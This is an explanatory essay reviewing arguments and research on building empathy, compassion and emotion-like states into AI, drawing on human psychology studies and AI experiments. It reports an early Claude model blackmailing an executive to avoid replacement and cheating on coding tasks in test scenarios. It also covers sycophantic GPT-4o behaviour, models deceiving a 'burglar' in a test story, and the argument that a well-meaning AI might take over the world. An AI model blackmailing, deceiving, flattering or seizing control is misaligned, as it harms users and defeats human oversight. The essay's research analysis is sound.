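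Byrnes is open to building in care, and has spent years trying to work out how human social drives operate, partly because he thinks the answer could help with alignment. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes a proposed "sympathy reward", which makes people feel good when their friends seem happy and bad when they seem to suffer. This has some of the joy detector's faults. It gives people a motive to look away from suffering, or to decide that the sufferer doesn't matter, and even some motive to slip antidepressants into a sad friend's drink. Most people don't do that, and Byrnes thinks the main reason is a separate drive to have others approve of them. If he is right, copying human sympathy alone would be a mistake, but sympathy can still do a lot of good when combined with the right other drives.

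### Learning care from examples

Much of the argument so far concerns systems trained to maximise a reward that somebody wrote down, but developers build chatbots differently. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of human writing, which includes many examples of people comforting, helping and forgiving one another. Further training then makes the kinder behaviour more common. Nobody has to define kindness for the model, just as parents don't have to define it for a child, though the model lacks the mechanisms a child is born with.

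This is probably the best reply to the charge that "make it care" is empty, and Byrnes accepts much of it. In his 2025 post, he says kind behaviour from today's language models is some evidence that they aren't secretly callous, because they get their habits from people, most of whom aren't callous.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not have given humans the goal of spreading their genes, because for most of history no human had the concept of genes. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so those concepts are available when training shapes the model's motivations. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks early understanding makes that motivation more likely.

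His main argument is that AI motives don't have to be fully human-like to be safe. He accepts that if a system with enormous power pursues some long-term outcome, slightly wrong values could produce a world people would find worthless. He wants developers to instead build AI that follows instructions safely and refuses to seize power, which depends mostly on how it judges actions. An agent that refuses to lie judges whether its next statement is a lie, so it won't tell one lie now to prevent five later. In the same way, a system that refused to drug people without their consent would reject plan B whatever the detector read. Such a refusal could come from quite alien machinery, just as image classifiers make mistakes no human would make but still work well enough to be useful.

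Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, also has reservations. He expects that people will want some systems to pursue long-term results with determination, and that those systems will look for ways around their rules. He thinks smarter-than-human AI with strange drives might turn down power, but he describes relying on that as extremely dangerous.

His argument helps people who want safe AI more than people who want empathic AI. Much of the safety comes from firm refusals, which an indifferent system could also make. A system that cared deeply about how people's lives turned out would have a reason to take charge of them. Carlsmith thinks even an AI with exactly the right long-term values would probably take over the world, and then run it well. Anyone who thinks people should stay in control has to count that as a failure of the strong claim. The modest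 claim still holds if developers build AI that both cares and is willing to accept correction.

### Would learned caring carry over?

*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* (2026) argues that a chatbot's kindness probably won't last in something much more powerful. The post traces human empathy to evolution among relatives and to the similarity of human brains, which lets one person partly re-create what another is feeling. An AI didn't evolve among relatives and doesn't have a brain like ours; it has learned to produce what a caring character would say. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* that an AI imitating a drunk person does not become drunk.

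In the comments, the post's author gives an analogy. An actor shadows a grieving man for a week and learns to copy him perfectly. Then a doctor offers to cure the man's dying parent for a hundred thousand dollars, which is all the man has. He pays at once. The doctor makes the actor the same offer, and he refuses because he was only there to do a job.

The analogy assumes that an actor with a life of his own exists underneath the performance. One commenter replied that a newly trained language model has no such hidden self, and that personality traits learned in training have repeatedly generalised broadly. Another disputed the evolutionary premise, arguing that humans are unusual in how much they cooperate with people who aren't close kin.

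Byrnes expects the kindness to fade even without a hidden actor. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people have already worked out, so to reach superintelligence, developers will have to rely on methods that search for whatever actions achieve a goal. Those methods lead to plan B again, because they turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a drive to maximise the chance that the human is happy, by force and drugs if necessary.

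Byrnes's sharp line between imitation and goal-seeking is hard to maintain. As a commenter pointed out, developers already train language models more and more by reward, which might produce a goal-seeking system that keeps the human-like goals it started with. In 2025, Byrnes saw early signs of the opposite in a small but increasing amount of callous behaviour among models with more of this training. Either way, his argument weakens the strong claim more than the modest one. Caring that might wear off is no guarantee of kindness, but to refute the modest claim Byrnes would have to show that a system that started out kind ends up no better than one that didn't.

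Researchers could look for signs that built-in care was wearing off before this became dangerous. One commenter on the 2026 post suggested giving AI agents a lot of freedom inside an elaborate video game and watching what they do with it. Another warned that a test offering a model real power tends to look suspicious, and that current models often notice.

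## What research on people shows about empathy and kindness

The idea of giving AI empathy is appealing because most people know someone kind who feels others' troubles keenly, and it is natural to suppose that the feeling causes the kindness. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether it does.

### Empathy and helping

The American psychologist Daniel Batson ran the best-known experiments. In one, students watched what they thought was live video of a young woman called Elaine receiving painful electric shocks, and the experimenter asked whether they would take the remaining shocks for her. If they refused, some students could leave after watching a little, while others would have to watch to the end. Batson reasoned that somebody who only wants to stop feeling upset will leave if leaving is easy. Most students who felt little concern for Elaine did leave when it was easy. Those who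 felt a lot of concern usually offered to take her place, even when they could have left.

In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson reports that 35 years of experiments gave "quite strong support" to the idea that concern for someone in need produces a genuine wish to help them. By concern he means feelings such as sympathy and tenderness, which are much closer to compassion than to sharing someone's pain.

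Some psychologists dispute the explanation. *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* (1997) argues that people make real sacrifices for others in whom they see something of themselves, and that empathy alone produces superficial help at best. Which account is right would matter little to Elaine, but if help depends on a sense of likeness, as it also does in Millidge's theory, an AI might have less reason to help people than people have to help one another.

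Outside the laboratory, empathic people do tend to be more helpful. *Is empathy associated with more prosocial behaviour?* (Yin and Wang, 2022) pooled 62 studies with 71,310 participants and found that helpful behaviour had a correlation of 0.30 with affective empathy and 0.32 with cognitive empathy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both traits follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 per cent of people with above-average empathy are also above average in helpfulness, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The other 40 per cent or so are less helpful than average.

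Depow and colleagues (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, found that people who empathised with somebody when they had an opportunity to in their daily lives were more likely to report a kind act within the same 15 minutes, with a correlation of 0.34.

These figures can't prove that empathy causes people to help. People often rate both their own empathy and their own good deeds, so those with a flattering view of themselves will score high on both. Cognitive empathy was linked to helping as strongly as affective empathy was, which is surprising because it also helps con artists deceive people. This is probably because most people who read others well also care about them a little, and the skill makes their help more useful. The 0.32 figure therefore gives little reason to expect kindness from a machine that can read people but doesn't care about them.

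### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour. On the usual account, psychopathic people have normal cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and the lack of affective empathy is why they treat others badly. If so, psychopathy is a natural experiment in how people behave with little affective empathy.

*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) pooled 72 articles covering 15,016 people. Those with more psychopathic traits reported less concern for others (a correlation of −0.29), as the usual account predicts, but they also reported less perspective taking (−0.22), a form of cognitive empathy. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) notes that two meta-analyses have found significant deficits in both affective and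 cognitive empathy, slightly larger for affective empathy.

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues doubt that people with psychopathy have an empathy deficit. Their 2025 review, which Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises, covered 66 studies of 5,711 people whom assessors had rated on the Psychopathy Checklist, the standard tool in prisons and courts. Of the 1,672 results, 89 per cent showed no statistically significant link between those ratings and empathy.

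Counting results in this way can mislead, because small studies often miss weak effects. But the studies with more statistical power had slightly more null results (89 per cent against 81), and a real effect should produce fewer. The correlations that Burghart and Mier found come from questionnaires, mostly filled in by ordinary members of the public. Psychopathy questionnaires include questions about coldness towards others, so some of the correlation arises because they overlap with the empathy questionnaires.

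Criminals in general don't fit the usual account very well either, because they don't seem to be especially good at reading other people. *The relation between empathy and offending* (Van Langen et al., 2014) compared offenders with non-offenders across 38 studies and found that offenders scored lower on both kinds of empathy, with a larger gap in cognitive empathy (0.43 standard deviations) than in affective empathy (0.19).

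Psychopathy is still some evidence for the modest claim, but weaker evidence than people often assume. Psychopathic people also tend to be impulsive, hostile and eager for excitement. These traits could account for much of the harm they do, and a machine without empathy need not have any of them.

### When empathy makes people unfair

Batson himself ran one of the experiments that most weaken the strong claim. *Immorality from empathy-induced altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) told participants about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child waiting for help from a charity. It asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how she felt. Everyone could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of other children on the waiting list. Participants who had imagined her feelings were significantly more likely to do so.

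In a companion experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. Those who felt empathy for one worker tended to favour that worker, even though the ones who did so agreed with the other participants that this was less fair and less moral.

In pooled results from many experiments of this type, asking people to stay objective lowers their concern, but asking them to imagine another person's feelings does not reliably raise it above its normal level. So the people who moved Sheri probably felt about as much concern as they normally would, and those who acted fairly had probably made a special effort to stay objective.

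Empathy is also a poor guide to how many people need help. *Why Don't People Help Others More?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave people the chance to donate to Save the Children. One group read that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Another group saw a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old from Malawi, and read that their gift would change her life. The second group gave more. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success, and the effect is probably smaller than early studies suggested, but nobody has found that empathy rises in proportion to the number of people in need.

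It also matters whom people feel empathy for. For *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (2017), Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. Participants who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. Empathy for their own group had the opposite effect, even after the researchers accounted for how empathic each person was in general. So increasing somebody's empathy could make a conflict worse if the extra empathy all went to their own side.

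Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin found that empathy can motivate people to hurt a bystander, according to PsyPost's *Exploring the connection between empathy, neurohormones and aggression* (2014), which reports on their work at the State University of New York at Buffalo. In their experiment, participants learned about a stranger who was competing against someone else for a cash prize, and decided how much painfully hot sauce the rival would have to taste first. They gave the rival, who had done nothing wrong, more sauce when the stranger was distressed about money and they felt empathy for them. Buffone and Poulin also linked the effect to variants of hormone-related genes, but such findings have a poor replication record and deserve less weight than the behavioural result.

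Empathy may not even benefit the person who receives it. In *Lying Because We Care*, a study described in *STUDY ALERT*, participants commented on a badly written essay. Those who felt compassion for the writer gave inflated feedback, which is pleasant to hear but doesn't help the writer improve. In other experiments, people who felt more empathy for a suffering accident victim were more inclined to let the victim die than to prolong a painful life. That may sometimes be the right decision, but it is alarming to let a powerful machine make it based on a feeling.

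These experiments refute the strong claim about people, because in some cases empathy made their behaviour worse. They are much weaker evidence against the modest claim. Batson's participants wronged the other children by trying to help a sick child, and people who felt nothing for any of the children might not have run a charity at all.

### Does low empathy make people aggressive?

For anyone worried about dangerous AI, whether empathy prevents harm matters more than whether it makes people helpful. The evidence from people that it prevents harm is surprisingly weak. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined 106 results from students, criminals and other adults, and found a correlation of only −0.11 between empathy and aggression. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 46 per cent of people with above-average empathy would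 still be above average in aggression. The link was a little stronger for verbal aggression (−0.20) than for physical (−0.12) or sexual aggression (−0.09).

The true link could be stronger than these studies found. They relied on a few questionnaires, and people who hurt others may not describe their own empathy accurately. Almost everyone in an ordinary sample has some empathy, so we may learn little about its complete absence from small differences within the normal range.

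One reason to expect only a weak link between empathy and behavior in people would not apply to a superintelligence. Fear of the police, a bad reputation and retaliation by the victim keeps most callous people from harming others most of the time. Only its own motives would restrain a system that nobody could punish, so a lack of concern for others could affect its behavior far more.

### Bloom's case against empathy

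Paul Bloom, then a psychologist at Yale, drew on much of this research to criticise affective empathy in *Against Empathy* (2016). The John Templeton Foundation summarises his case as saying that empathy is a biased emotion, at best unreliable and at worst harmful, because it leads people to care most about their own group. Bloom compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark.

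Bloom prefers compassion guided by reason, which means caring about people without having to share their pain, and then working out who needs help most. A doctor who felt each patient's terror would soon be exhausted and no better at medicine. This is an attractive model for AI because it requires concern and good judgement but doesn't require the machine to suffer.

But compassion has some of the same faults as empathy. Batson's participants felt concern for Sheri's welfare, which is what most people mean by compassion, and that concern still led them to put her ahead of the other children. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reasoning, but most of the fairness would have to come from the reasoning.

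Compassion for one person can sometimes make people gentler toward another. In *Compassion for one reduces punishment for another*, participants saw somebody cheat for money, and some then felt compassion for a different person who was suffering nearby. Those participants punished the cheater less. This is nearly the opposite of the hot-sauce result, and the obvious difference is that hurting the cheater would not have helped the person in distress. Compassion may make people gentler with everyone except those who stand in the way of the person they feel for.

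Compassion may be hard to increase. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* pooled trials of meditation and found that compassion rose only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, and when the comparison group was on a waiting list. Meditation did not reduce aggression or prejudice.

### Replies to Bloom

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence against Bloom. The study included 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, 119 effective altruists (members of a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good) and 176 members of the general public. The organ donors scored higher than the public on concern for others, whereas they should have had less empathy than most people if empathy ties people to those close to them. The effective altruists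 reasoned better than the public but were no more empathic, and they were worse at recognising emotions in written statements.

Law and colleagues then looked at who behaved impartially. Among both kinds of altruist, people with more empathy chose effective charities over ineffective ones more often, even after the researchers accounted for reasoning ability. In all three groups, more empathic people were more inclined to value distant strangers. Higher overall empathy scores were not significantly linked to lower generosity on any measure, but effective altruists and members of the public with higher reasoning scores gave away a significantly smaller share of their income, perhaps because they thought harder about what else they could do with it.

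The empathy score combined concern for others, awareness of one's own feelings and a lack of psychopathic traits. None of these is the same as sharing somebody's pain, so Bloom could reasonably read the result as support for compassion. That reading doesn't account for the organ donors, though, because earlier brain scans found unusually strong overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's. The study can't show what causes what in either case. People who give a kidney to a stranger are unusual in many ways, and empathy may be only one of the reasons they do it.

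Another reply is that the bias isn't fixed. Daryl Cameron, a psychologist at Penn State, argues that people can extend their empathy if they are motivated to make the effort. On this view, people feel little for foreigners partly because they don't try to feel more.

Some researchers also think children need affective empathy to acquire a conscience. A toddler who hits a playmate and finds the crying unpleasant has a reason not to do it again, and may later extend the lesson to people far away. If these researchers are right, adults can reason impartially about strangers only because they once felt bad about someone in particular, and Bloom's rational compassion depends on the affective empathy he wants to discard.

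Psychopathy should be the test case for this theory, but the evidence from it offers only limited support. Larsen cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies and 4,376 people that found only subtle differences in psychopathic people's moral judgement, which were not robust. The theory could still be right about what moves people to act on their judgements. It would be hard to apply to AI, though, because a language model learns moral concepts from text, without having caused anyone distress.

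### Anger, envy and spite

Emotions include anger, envy and spite, though people who want to give AI emotions seldom mean all of them. An envious person may want a neighbour to lose something even if nobody gains by it. National Affairs' *The dark side* includes research by Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr on why people pay to punish those who break social rules, where one motive is a desire to hurt the offender. Developers also can't easily keep the pleasant emotions and leave out the rest. In an experiment with 406 people, Urbanska and colleagues (2019) found that empathy with a victim of inequality led people to perceive more injustice, apparently by making them share the victim's anger. That anger can move people to put injustices right, but it can also lead them to hurt others.

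### What carries over to AI

Some human failings come from having a body and limited attention. People get tired of listening to troubles and start to avoid them. A machine need not do either, and it could attend to a million people separately.

Bloom and Cameron, who had taken opposite sides in the argument about human empathy, wrote *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) with Inzlicht and another researcher. The paper describes giving ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments. ChatGPT did not express less empathy for strangers or for particular ethnic or religious groups, and the empathy it expressed did not decline over time. It also declined to favour a person it had sympathised with, citing fairness, whereas many of Batson's participants did favour such a person. These were informal tests of an early system, and they measured what it wrote. A system that controlled a real waiting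 list might behave differently.

An AI could still end up partial in two ways. If it learned to care from people, it could also learn their favouritism, since people write far more about one child trapped in a well than about a million children with malaria. Developers could also make it partial on purpose, because a company that sells a personal assistant wants it to look after the customer. The customer's rivals could then be harmed, much like the contestant who was given the hot sauce.

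Hinton's idea of a maternal AI has this problem. Mothers are strongly partial to their own children. A good mother will put her child ahead of a thousand strangers, and most people admire her for it. The AI would have to feel that way about billions of people at once, even when they want incompatible things, and no human mother has had to do that.

Perfectly impartial concern can also be dangerous in a powerful system. The joy detector's total counts everyone equally, and drugging all ten people gives the highest total.

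Tireless sympathy can also go wrong on a smaller scale. Inzlicht and colleagues warn that a chatbot with unconditional empathy might validate someone's wish to exploit the people close to them. A human friend would probably get fed up and object.

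## What happens when AI systems are given empathy or emotion-like states

Researchers have built versions of empathy, guilt and emotion into artificial agents and language models, and have compared these systems with similar ones that lack them. Testing the modest claim requires this kind of comparison.

An AI can sound warm, have emotion-like states or act for someone's good, and none of these guarantees the others. A con artist's chatbot could sound warm to a widow while emptying her account. Her bank's fraud filter may do her more good, even though it never says anything kind. Most experiments measure only one or two of these properties, so their results may not hold for the others.

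### Simulated agents that share hunger

Much work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise people's feelings and respond with suitable expressions of sympathy. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this is dangerous on its own. A machine with cognitive empathy but no affective empathy, they say, is just a more capable sociopath, because it can detect what hurts people but has no reason to avoid it. They propose giving machines a sense of vulnerability. Such a machine would have something like a body that it had to maintain and that could be harmed, and it would learn to treat harm to others somewhat as it treats harm to itself.

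Kingson Man, one of those colleagues, later tested part of this idea in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). The set-up is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. Two simulated agents are each either fed or hungry. Only one can reach the food, and at every step it either eats or passes food to its partner. A fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10 per cent chance of going hungry, and the run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row. The agent with the food learns by trial and error to keep its own discomfort low. Its discomfort is about 0.05 when it is fed and about 3 when it is hungry.

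In the basic version, this agent had no information about its partner's state. Yoshida and Man gave some agents a simple form of cognitive empathy by letting them see when the partner was hungry. They gave others a simple form of affective empathy by adding half of the partner's discomfort to the agent's own. A third group had both.

Agents that could only see their partner's hunger did no better than agents that saw nothing. They rarely passed food, and the runs ended early. Agents that shared the partner's discomfort kept both alive, because feeding a hungry partner reduced their own discomfort by about 1.5 points, while skipping a meal when already fed carried a one-in-ten risk of adding about 3 points, an average increase of only 0.3. These agents passed food when the partner needed it if they could see its state, and far more often than necessary if they couldn't.

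In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food across a small grid and work out its partner's state from an outward expression, which it learned to read by studying its own. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent could read its partner's expression but didn't share its discomfort, about 1,200 when it shared the discomfort but had never learned to read expressions, and about 2,800 when it did both. Reading expressions didn't help unless the agent also shared its partner's discomfort.

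This experiment measured what agents did for each other, and it supports Christov-Moore's warning about cognitive empathy. It gives weaker support to the proposed remedy. Yoshida and Man included the partner's hunger in the quantity that the agent minimises, so we would expect the agent to reduce it. Feeding the partner was also the only way to make it comfortable in this environment, which had nothing like the drugs that fooled the joy detector. The agents that let their partners go hungry were just as vulnerable as the ones that helped. Vulnerability gave each agent a reason to look after itself, but it was the added hunger term that led agents to feed their partners.

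Vulnerability might still help a machine understand what harm is like, since these agents used their own states to learn about their partners. But both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way, and a person and a data centre have no such shared way of expressing their states.

### Guilt, and agents that exploit it

Guilt could restrain an AI when nobody can punish it. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) studied whether guilt would survive among agents that don't have it. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player always scores higher in a single round by cheating, but both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Some agents lost points after cheating, which represented the pain of guilt, and cooperated from then on. Agents tended to copy the strategies of those that scored higher,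 so successful strategies spread.

In an invented example, guilt helps two players who both feel it but leaves a guilt-prone player open to exploitation by a guiltless one. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, that a player who feels guilty loses 1 point, and that a game lasts ten rounds. Two guilt-prone players who both cheat in the first round, feel guilty and then cooperate nine times finish with 17 points each. Two guiltless players who always cheat finish with 0. But when a guilt-prone player meets a guiltless cheat, the guilt-prone player finishes with −10 points and the cheat with 27.

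One defence is to feel guilty only if the other player feels guilty too. This protects an agent from guiltless cheats, but finding out what the other player feels also lowers the agent's payoff. Unconditional guilt was easy to exploit in populations where any agent could meet any other. It did better in networks where agents dealt only with their neighbours, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters and mostly met each other. Both kinds of guilt then spread across a wider range of payoff losses, and cooperation rose.

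Cimpeanu and colleagues measured cooperation, and their "guilt" is emotion-like only in a minimal sense, because it consists of a penalty followed by a change of behaviour. Their model also doesn't cover an agent far stronger than its partners. It does identify the problem that a caring AI may have to compete with uncaring ones, which people debating a single caring superintelligence tend to miss. Conditional guilt, the kind that resists exploitation, would be unsettling in a powerful system because it switches off towards anyone who seems to feel no guilt.

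### Language models that sound warm

A sympathetic manner is the easiest kind of empathy to give a language model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else changes when developers make a model sound sympathetic. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, then fine-tuned five language models on the rewritten replies.

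An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o. GPT-4o had to keep every factual detail and change only the style, by expressing empathy, offering reassurance and "validating their feelings". The instructions did not include any request to agree with false beliefs.

The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes. The original models had error rates of between 4 and 35 per cent, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic range of 10 to 30 points.)

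The gap grew when users seemed to need kindness most. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm such beliefs. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

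Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. The researchers also trained three models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style, and these stayed about as accurate as the originals and were sometimes more accurate. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, also tended to produce errors, though fewer and less consistently.

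These findings concern the models' manner. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, so even someone with bad intentions could score highly. They didn't measure emotion-like states, and nobody trained these models to care what happened to the user. The result is therefore good evidence that a warm manner can make conduct worse, but poor evidence about compassion. The models did behave like people who felt compassion for the writer of a bad essay and praised it too much, and they may have learned the habit from humans. The researchers suggest that human writing contains many situations in which warmth and honesty conflict, and that people rating chatbots may reward the warm answer over the correct one.

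They also don't think the trade-off is inevitable. Developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. It is not yet known whether this would work, and some commercial developers may already balance warmth and accuracy better than this experiment did.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had run into a version of the problem a year earlier, with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

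OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

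The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it launched the update because of the good results. It later said this was the wrong decision and that it would add tests for sycophancy.

This is limited evidence about empathy, because OpenAI was not trying to build empathy, changed several things at once, and calls its explanation an early assessment. But the thumbs-up button records whether people are pleased, which makes it about as close as a real product has come to the joy detector. For a few days, a very large number of people had a chatbot that pleased them more but was worse for them. Anyone who wants to train compassion into an AI will need some measure of it, and users' approval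 is the easiest one to collect.

### Emotion-like states inside Claude

Researchers can now look inside a model and partly tell whether it is in a state that works like desperation or only sounds desperate. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes this work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each one.

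The patterns responded to the meaning of a situation as well as its wording. In one example, a user said they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller. As the researchers raised the stated dose towards a lethal one, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. A "loving" pattern became active when a user said everything was terrible, and an "angry" one when somebody asked for help getting young, poorer users to spend more time on a product.

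To find out whether these patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them artificially. One test cast an early version of the model as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Left alone, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The same two patterns had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. (Anthropic notes that the released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail.)

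A moderate increase in "angry" led to more blackmail, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently because the model hesitated less. A developer who removed only the unpleasant emotions might therefore remove a restraint on harmful behavior.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can have emotion-like states in the sense used here, since changing the state changed what the model did. Anthropic says none of it shows that the model feels anything. The findings give mixed support to the suggestion that we should give AI emotions. Emotion-like states can make conduct better or worse, depending on the state, and a system that learned from human writing already has some of both kinds. The findings also raise a problem for Christov-Moore's proposal. The blackmailing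 model faced something like death, and the state that resembled desperation made it more willing to harm a person to avoid it. A machine with more to lose might face such situations more often.

The study did not test compassion. The "loving" pattern was active during a sympathetic reply, but that doesn't show that the pattern made the reply better for the person receiving it. The patterns are also mostly short-lived. They represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current text, including the emotions of characters in a story, so they look more like passing moods than lasting attachments.

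The model's tone was a poor guide to these states. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic suggests monitoring the internal patterns directly, and warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide those patterns.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

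Another approach is to change how a model represents other people. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues took the idea for *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) from brain research that links empathy to an overlap between how people process their own experiences and other people's. Millidge's theory of empathy, in which similar internal codes lead to shared feelings, relies on much the same overlap.

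The researchers' main test was a short story in which the model and a burglar called Bob are in a house and both want to steal the same expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks it to tell him. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with a cheap object instead.

The training used pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one, the model is told that it wants to steal something and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to him. The training then made the model's internal activity more alike for the two prompts. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers. One column is for models that were only told to be honest, and the last is for a different story about a treasure hunt.

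| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob in the treasure hunt almost every time, so the effect of training carried over fully to this task in the two larger models but not at all in the smallest. General ability fell only slightly. The models could also still tell Bob's beliefs from their own, though the largest model's score on a test of this fell from 100 to 95 per cent.

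These effects are large, and they concern what the models do rather than how they sound. But they may not show that the models became more honest in general. If a model wants the expensive object and has to recommend a room to itself, it will choose the room with the object in it. A model that has learned to process the two prompts alike will give Bob the same answer, whether or not it has become more honest elsewhere. The treasure hunt is some evidence against this reading, though it also involves competing with Bob for something valuable. The link to overlap is also a little uncertain for Gemma, which showed no increase on the measure used for the other two models. The researchers found an increase only when they looked at a different part of the network.

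The experiment did not measure concern for Bob, and it would be odd if it had, since the "honest" answer helps a burglar find what he wants to steal. A system that pursued other people's goals as readily as its own would be pleasant to deal with, but it would need a further reason to care whether those goals were good for anyone.

### Training on texts about compassion

The research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) has tried to teach compassion more directly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used AI to generate about 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports, that linked being a good AI assistant with concern for animals. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent organisations consider and that tends to accompany good results, without ever telling the model that it ought to care. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose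 animals partly because developers' ordinary safety training includes little about them, which makes the effect of the new material easier to see.

They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these documents and gave it 26 questions about situations involving animals, including some fictional species. Another AI judged whether the answers showed compassionate reasoning. The model scored 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on sample questions and compassionate answers. The effect also extended to compassion for humans, whom the documents did not discuss, and the model did no worse on standard safety tests.

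The two methods are harder to compare than they seem, because the model trained on documents was given about 27 times as much relevant text. Still, the spread from animals to people offers some support for the modest claim, since it suggests that a model can learn something broader than a rule about animals.

The advantage disappeared after Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the model further on 5,000 examples that had nothing to do with animals. This was a small amount of the sort of training that every commercial model gets, and it wasn't meant to remove the compassion. The model also hadn't become more powerful or rewritten its own code.

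The subject of later training affects how much compassion a model keeps. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model that had read compassionate documents, then trained one copy on programming and another to be a helpful assistant. The programming copy kept more of its compassion, scoring 32 percentage points higher on the questions about animals. The gap was 26 points when the questions were in other languages, although all the later training was in English.

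Training a model to be helpful does more damage than training it to code, possibly because helpfulness training covers the same subjects. A model that practises answering questions about cooking lobster as directly as possible also practises not mentioning the lobster's welfare, whereas programming exercises don't involve animals.

Both CaML studies measured what a small model writes in response to moral questions. Thoughtful answers are closer to compassion than a friendly tone, but a system can write thoughtfully about suffering and do nothing about it. Seawell and colleagues recommend that developers who want to preserve values from earlier training use programming data. But a company that sells a general assistant can hardly leave out helpfulness training, so it would probably have to keep teaching compassion alongside it and check at the end how much compassion remained.
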